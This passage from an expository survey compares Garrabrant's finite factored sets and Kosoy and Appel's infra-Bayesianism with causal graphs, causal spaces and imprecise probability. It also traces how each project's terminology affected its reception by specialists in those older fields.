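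In the factored space, four combinations of (s, r₁, r₀) are possible when the relay is on: (on, on, on), (on, on, off), (off, on, on) and (off, off, on). None of the three factors can vary independently of the other two. For example, combining s from the third with r₁ and r₀ from the second gives (off, on, off), in which the relay is off. The switch's conditional history therefore contains s, r₁ and r₀. The lamp's state is l₁, so its conditional history contains only l₁. When the relay is off, the switch's conditional history is the same and the lamp's contains only l₀. The histories are disjoint in both cases, so the two methods agree.

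They also agree if nobody knows the state of the relay. The path in the graph is then open. In the factored space, the switch's history contains s and the lamp's history contains all five factors, so the two histories overlap. They agree for the nodes of any graph, so the classical theorem about d-separation is a special case.

One could add Pearl's interventions to the converted space. Turning the relay on would mean setting both r₁ and r₀ to "on" and leaving the other factors alone. The lamp would then be on with probability 0.9, as in Pearl's theory. But this requires knowing that r₁ and r₀ belong to the relay, and that information comes from the graph.

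Reading the factors as counterfactuals would be riskier. In the treatment example, one factor would determine whether a patient recovers if treated, and another whether the patient recovers if untreated. The conversion makes these factors independent. A treated patient who recovered would then have had a probability of 1/2 of recovering without treatment, whereas the two models above give 1 and 0. Neither the graph nor the data supports any of these probabilities over the others. Garrabrant and colleagues use the factors only to derive independences, and assuming they are independent does no harm for that purpose.

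The conversion also leaves out independences that the graph does not imply. If the relay copies the switch correctly nine times in ten in either position, whether the two match is independent of the switch. In the converted space, this independence is a coincidence because it requires r₁ to be on exactly as often as r₀ is off. The independence is structural in a smaller space with one factor for the switch and another for whether the relay makes an error. Garrabrant's method for inferring time order uses independences of this kind, so its additional conclusions come from spaces other than the one converted from switch → relay.

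On the whole, the 2024 paper brings the theory closer to causal graphs. It translates every graph into a factored space while preserving the graph's structure. Mayer points out that structural independence recovers the links between the original variables, and structural time recovers the directions of the arrows. The paper also extends the theory of independence to variables that graphs handle badly. But it replaces no other part of Pearl's theory, and someone who wants to know the effect of a drug still needs a graph or something equivalent.

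### Infinite spaces

Garrabrant had good reason to limit his 2021 paper to finite sets. In the AXRP interview, he gave two examples of problems that arise with infinite strings of bits when each bit is a factor.

The first compares the questions "Are all the bits 0?" and "Are all the bits 1?" If the bits are independent, at least one of the questions has probability zero of being answered "yes", so the answers are independent in every permitted distribution. But answering either question requires every bit, so Garrabrant thought it made no sense to call them orthogonal.

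The second example is the question "Are there finitely many 1s?" One can answer it after discarding any finite number of bits, so no smallest set of factors determines the answer, and the definition of history fails. Defining the history as the factors common to all sufficient sets would make it empty. This is less strange than it looks, because Kolmogorov's zero-one law implies that the probability of a yes is 0 or 1 whenever the bits are independent. Garrabrant still disliked this definition, because many properties of histories would no longer hold.

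Mayer extends the theory to infinitely many factors and continuous values by adding a reference distribution. He considers only distributions that make the factors independent and assign probability zero to the same events as the reference. Events of probability zero then don't affect histories. If every bit is fair under the reference, each of the three questions above has a single answer with probability one, so all three count as constants and have empty histories.

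A history can depend on the reference. Suppose that under a different reference, the nth bit is 1 with probability 1/2ⁿ. The string of all 0s then has a probability of about 0.29, and the history of "Are all the bits 0?" contains every bit. The string of all 1s still has probability zero, so the history of "Are all the bits 1?" is empty. The two questions are structurally independent under both references, which is the conclusion Garrabrant resisted.

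With these changes, Mayer proves that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent in all the distributions he considers. In a finite space, two factors remain independent given an event if every combination of their remaining values is still possible, but this simple test no longer works in his setting. Mayer constructs a continuous example in which each value of a variable Z leaves two possible values for each factor and all four combinations possible, yet the factors are dependent given Z.

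The dependence arises because a single value of Z has probability zero, so the relative weights of the four combinations come from ever smaller regions around them. In Mayer's example, three regions have equal size and the fourth is 15/16 as large. Each factor takes its first value with probability 0.508. If the factors were independent, both would take their first values with probability 0.258, but the actual probability is 0.254. A list of possible combinations is therefore not enough to test for independence, but checking one suitable distribution is.

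Mayer's theory does not yet cover continuous time in the way Garrabrant hoped. A process in discrete steps has separate probabilities for each step, and Mayer expects his proofs to extend to such processes. In continuous time, changing the probabilities between two moments affects those at the moments in between, and he considers it unclear how to generalize the theory.

In the interview, Garrabrant proposed another extension, for probabilities that are exactly one half. It would add symmetries to a factored set, such as a rule that swapping 0 and 1 in the second bit changes nothing. The second bit would then always be fair, so the first bit would be independent of the exclusive-or of the two bits in every permitted distribution. But their histories would still overlap, so the fundamental theorem would need a new form.

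### How causal inference handles the same limits

Causal graph methods have handled deterministic variables since at least 1990, when Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Pearl introduced D-separation. This rule treats a variable as known if the observed variables determine it through the graph. Suppose a record copies a switch exactly and controls two lamps. Under ordinary d-separation, observing the switch doesn't separate the lamps, because the path through the record remains open. D-separation treats the record as known too, which blocks the path.

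D-separation uses the fact that a variable is a function of its parents, but not which function it is. If Z is the exclusive-or of X and Y, then X and Z together determine Y, so Y is independent of everything else given X and Z. If Z is instead the inclusive-or of X and Y, this no longer holds, because X = 1 and Z = 1 do not determine Y. The graph is the same in both cases, so D-separation gives the same answer. Factored spaces distinguish the two cases because they contain the functions. D-separation has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of the functions or a list of all possible worlds.

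Causal abstraction gives each level of description its own causal model and defines a map between the models. One can then ask whether an intervention has the same effect at both levels. Suppose two heaters warm a room and a coarser model mentions only their total power. If the temperature depends only on the total, every way of setting the total to 10 units has the same effect, and the coarser model is accurate. If one heater is closer to the thermometer, setting the total to 10 has no definite effect, because the measured temperature also depends on how the power is split between the heaters.

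Factored spaces cannot express this test because they lack interventions. But they put both levels into one space, so one can check whether a variable at one level is independent of a variable at the other. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that causal abstraction needs separate models because no single graph correctly represents variables from both levels.

*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park et al., 2023) takes the opposite approach to factored spaces and makes interventions the basic objects. A causal space is a probability distribution on a product of components, with a causal kernel for every subset of the components. The kernel gives the distribution of the whole system after someone sets those components to particular values. There are two axioms: intervening on nothing changes nothing, and the components someone sets keep their assigned values.

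In one of their examples, the components are the altitude and temperature of a random place, which average 1,000 meters and 10°C. Fixing the altitude at 1,020 meters lowers the expected temperature to 9°C. Heating the place to 11°C leaves its expected altitude at 1,000 meters, but learning that it is 11°C there lowers the expected altitude to 985 meters.

Causal spaces can represent influences that run in both directions, which an acyclic graph excludes. In a model of a rice market, fixing the supply at 3 million tonnes leads to an average price of 4,500 won per kilogram, while fixing the price at 6,000 won leads to an average supply of 4 million tonnes. Causal spaces also cover continuous time. If someone sets a randomly moving particle's position at a given moment, its later path starts from there and its past stays the same. Park and colleagues note that no earlier moment can be the direct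 cause of a later one, because another moment always lies between them. Garrabrant gave a similar reason for abandoning direct causes.

The framework is this general because it assumes what other theories try to derive. Ten components require 1,024 kernels, and the axioms hardly restrict how they relate to one another. Park and colleagues acknowledge that existing frameworks are much better at expressing the assumptions needed to estimate effects from observational data, and they leave most of the work on counterfactuals for later.

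Causal spaces don't treat functions of variables as factored spaces do, because the components of a causal space must be able to vary separately. Park and colleagues explain why with a die. Making a six certain reduces the probability of every other result to zero as a matter of logic, not as a causal effect. If a gas's temperature and the energies of its particles were both components, the definition of a causal space would require kernels for settings in which the temperature is inconsistent with the energies.

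*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) relates levels of description through maps between separate causal spaces, much as causal abstraction does. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) still takes the kernels as given, whereas a structural causal model derives the effects of interventions from its equations.

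## Exchange with imprecise probability and causal inference research

Starting from an established theory can give a project readers who already understand much of it, theorems to reuse, and specialists who notice when a result is wrong or already known. Kosoy and Appel started from imprecise probability and Garrabrant from causal graphs, but all three first explained their work to people interested in AI alignment, in forum posts and talks. Their terminology has partly determined how much contact they have had since then with researchers in the two older fields.

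### How infra-Bayesianism changed its vocabulary

Kosoy has said that infra-Bayesianism is new mainly because it combines imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, and because of consequences such as physicalism and the way its agents respond to predictors. She did not count the update rule as new, because economists had published an equivalent one in 1993. She also doubted that the theory's guarantees depend on such a rule, and she was unsure how general the sets of a-measures need to be. Physicalism seemed to work better with a broader class than credal sets, while her first results on learning suggested a narrower one.

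By this account, a specialist in imprecise probability should find the basic objects fairly familiar and their use in learning new. The terminology of the 2020 posts made this hard to see. The posts introduced sa-measures, infradistributions and infrakernels, and they used "belief function" for a rule that assigns a set of a-measures to each policy. In imprecise probability, that term already meant a kind of lower probability that Glenn Shafer described in 1976.

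In a notice at the top of Diffractor's introduction, the authors now advise newcomers to start elsewhere, because the posts use obsolete notation and are not designed for teaching. They add that the posts contain some results that no other text covers. Checking those results therefore requires learning the obsolete notation. Some readers wanted infra-Bayesianism explained in older terms, and in March 2023 a forum contest offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory.

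The authors now recommend Gelb's 2025 series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. For simplicity, Gelb uses only credal sets until the last of its five parts, where she needs more general objects to describe repeated Newcomb-like problems. Someone who knows imprecise probability could follow most of the series, but it still uses its own names for some older ideas. For example, it calls a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities come from credal sets a "crisp supra-MDP", while other researchers call it a robust Markov decision process.

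The papers on learning moved further toward established terminology. Kosoy called the bandits in her 2024 thesis "imprecise". She explains in *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits*, a forum post about the thesis, that "infra-Bayesian" did not fit the title because the regret bound holds for the worst hypothesis in the class and so is not Bayesian. The journal version also uses the older terms "credal set" and "lower prevision".

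In a paper published a year after the thesis, Appel and Kosoy replaced "infra-Bayesian" with "robust", a word from reinforcement learning, and put the link to imprecise probability in a footnote. The paper's forum announcement, *New paper infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory*, kept the old name and emphasized a connection with logical induction. The paper requires no knowledge of either theory. Kosoy and Pathak also use the word "robust", in "robust bandits", but they define credal sets on their second page and credit Levi and Walley.

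### Where the work has appeared

The table shows the main works on learning and on factored sets, with the 2020 posts for comparison, as of October 2026.

| Work | Where it appeared | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Diffractor | Online forum, 2020 | Sa-measures, infradistributions |
| Kosoy, on imprecise bandits | *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, July 2025 | Credal sets, lower previsions |
| Appel and Kosoy | Conference on Learning Theory, 2025 | Robust models, imprecise beliefs |
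| Kosoy, on ambiguous online learning | Conference on Learning Theory, 2026 | Sets of labels |
| Aryal and colleagues | Workshop at the Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2026 | A-measures, infradistributions |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Preprint, October 2026 | Robust bandits, credal sets |
| Garrabrant | Preprint, 2021 | Factors, histories, orthogonality |
| Garrabrant and colleagues | Preprint, December 2024 | Background variables, structural independence |

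Kosoy and Appel have published three papers in two leading venues for machine learning and learning theory, neither of which specializes in imprecise probability. The journal paper went through at least one round of revision between November 2024 and April 2025, so Kosoy did get outside scrutiny, although the published paper does not include the reviews.

That paper also contains a result about which credal sets are easy to learn, which specialists in imprecise probability could use. Kosoy found that learning works best when the credal sets are affine. If an affine set contains two distributions, it also contains every other distribution on the line through them, including those beyond the two. Linear equations define such sets, but inequalities generally do not. According to Kosoy, hypotheses that put only an inequality on the expected reward, such as "at least 0.7", often have poor regret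 bounds. Yet inequalities are very common in imprecise probability, as in the example of the urn with a probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6.

Equations can still leave some probabilities unspecified, as in another of Kosoy's examples. A doctor sets a patient's doses every month, and the patient may have any of three symptoms. The probability of the first depends on the doses and on an unknown constant for that patient. Nobody can predict the second, which has no probability at all. The probability of the third, given whether the other two are present, again depends on the doses and on unknown constants. These conditions amount to linear equations, so her algorithm has a regret of order √T here, up to logarithmic factors.

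Shared definitions also make it easier to see which older results might carry over. Researchers in online learning have studied "smoothed" adversaries, which may not concentrate too much probability on any outcome. With ten outcomes, for example, each might be limited to a probability of at most 0.2. Kosoy and Pathak point out that the permitted distributions form a credal set, so smoothed adversaries are a special case of the adversaries they study. Efficient algorithms exist for learning against smoothed adversaries, given a subroutine that finds the best hypothesis for a data set. But those algorithms assume that the learner already knows the credal set, so they do not solve robust bandits.

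### Readers outside AI alignment

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, list infra-Bayesianism among machine learning topics that use imprecise probability, and cite three works on it. They study programming languages, and their paper addresses a closely related difficulty without building on Kosoy and Appel's results.

Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and also makes a yes-or-no choice whose probability is unknown. If the choice is "yes", the program prints "red". Otherwise it prints "green" after heads and "blue" after tails. A bet pays 0.5 on red, 1 on green and 0 on blue. If the program makes one choice before the toss, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 whatever the probability of "yes". If it makes a separate choice after each result of the toss, the worst case is "yes" after heads and "no" after tails, so the lowest expected value is 0.25.

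The two programs are clearly different, but Liell-Cock and Staton show that some natural rules for rearranging code would make them equivalent. Their solution is to name every unknown choice, so that the code records whether two branches share it. The separate choices produce a rectangular credal set, but the shared choice does not. COPY and REVERSE HEADS differ in the same way from the larger set that makes conditioning safe. Kosoy and Appel keep track of such links between branches with constants instead of names. Nobody seems to have worked out how the two solutions are related, although a common starting point should make this kind of exchange possible.

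A second sign of outside attention is a short entry titled *infra-Bayesianism* on nLab, a wiki for mathematicians. The entry places the theory under imprecise probability and describes infradistributions as a generalization of credal sets. It was last revised in May 2023.

Specialists would probably question Kosoy's reference to "the correct update rule". According to *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025), a paper about repeatedly updating credal sets, no single operation deserves to be called "the" update of an imprecise probability model. That view is compatible with Kosoy's claim if "correct" means "dynamically consistent", but economists have defended other rules for other purposes. The paper's theorems concern operations that turn one credal set into another, so they do not apply directly to the infra-Bayesian update, which usually produces something other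 than a credal set.

These examples don't replace a citation count, and specialists may have discussed infra-Bayesianism elsewhere. Kosoy presented ambiguous online learning at a mathematics seminar in January 2026, but the seminar was at the Technion, her own university. Aryal and colleagues come from more than a dozen institutions, but they worked together through SPAR, a mentoring program for AI safety research, so their paper is weak evidence of interest outside that field.

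### How finite factored sets approached causal inference

Garrabrant wanted to replace Pearl's theory, but in his introductory talk he called Pearl's work the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein. In slides for an event at the Topos Institute, a center for applied category theory, he described his approach as heavily inspired by Pearl but free of graphical models. The event presented the theory to mathematicians, who were well placed to judge the algebra but may not have known the literature on causal discovery.

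When readers discussed using a kind of graph to explain factored sets, Garrabrant replied that graphs seem natural only in comparison with Pearl. He said a long introduction for researchers who learn causal structure from data might start with graphs but would eventually drop them. He was also interested in uses of the theory other than inferring time order, and the comparison with Pearl matters less for those uses.

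Garrabrant's 2021 paper did not provide that introduction. Of its ten references, only Pearl's book *Causality* comes from the causal inference literature. It omits the 1990 work on D-separation and the 2009 work on additive noise, which both covered some of the same ground. Garrabrant did know that parts of Pearl's theory allow deterministic relationships, as he told AXRP. But without comparisons to this earlier work, a specialist could not easily tell what the paper added.

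The 2024 paper addresses specialists much more directly. Garrabrant and colleagues first acknowledge that causal graphs are useful when the relevant variables are known and share a level of description. They then describe a problem that causal inference researchers already face. The data may be the pixels of an image, while the causes of interest are the positions of objects, which are functions of the pixels. They offer factored space models as an alternative to graphs for such cases, and present their main theorem as a generalization of the classical d-separation theorem.

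In December 2024, Mayer listed this paper as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*. An April 2026 copy of the IT University of Copenhagen's research database still listed it as a working paper. This does not mean that the journal rejected it, because such databases are often out of date and reviews can take years. If the journal sent it to referees, specialists in causality will have examined the theory, whatever they decided.

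Most of the public criticism so far has come from forum readers. One raised the problem of people above the median height and age, for which the method has no model. Another wrote that he had thought about factored sets a good deal over a year or two but kept returning to Pearl's diagrams. He suspected the combinatorial presentation was part of the reason.

### Whether new words helped

Established terms can carry unwanted assumptions, which is a reason to coin new ones. Calling a set of a-measures a credal set would suggest that halving a payoff always halves its value. The word "robust" causes a similar problem, because most research on learning in robust Markov decision processes assumes that each credal set is a ball around a known type of center, and that the learner trains in an environment where the centers are the true probabilities, such as a simulation. Appel and Kosoy want an agent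 to learn directly from the real world, so they have to explain that they make neither assumption.

Garrabrant could make the same argument about the word "variable". In a causal graph, two variables with identical values can have different causes and effects, and he wanted a theory in which they cannot. Calling them partitions makes that requirement clear from the start.

But new terms can mislead too. Kosoy dropped "Bayesian" from the title of her thesis because it did not describe the result. Garrabrant's "time" puts one teacher's total before another's even if the other teacher finished first. He has admitted that he chose his names and presentation partly because he was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not list the number of factorizations. In 2024 he and his co-authors replaced "orthogonality" with "structural independence", a much more informative term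 for specialists.

The main objection to a private vocabulary is that it leads to duplicated work. Infra-Bayesianism has mostly avoided this because Kosoy and Appel looked for equivalents. They credited the economists with the update rule and said that their own basic duality theorem was not new. Kosoy also recognized a 2020 result about zero-sum games as a regret bound for her setting, though it had not been described that way. Finite factored sets did worse, since Peters and colleagues had already published a test in 2009 for the independence that MIRI said in its slides Pearl's framework hides. A referee who worked on causal discovery would probably have pointed this out.

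Unfamiliar terms also reduce the number of people who can check a proof. The three infra-Bayesian papers in the journal and the main conference proceedings use credal sets or sets of labels. Of the reviewed works in the table, only the workshop paper uses a-measures, and it tests a program without proving new theorems about them. There is therefore least evidence of specialist review for the parts of the theory that differ most from imprecise probability, including the Nirvana trick and physicalism.
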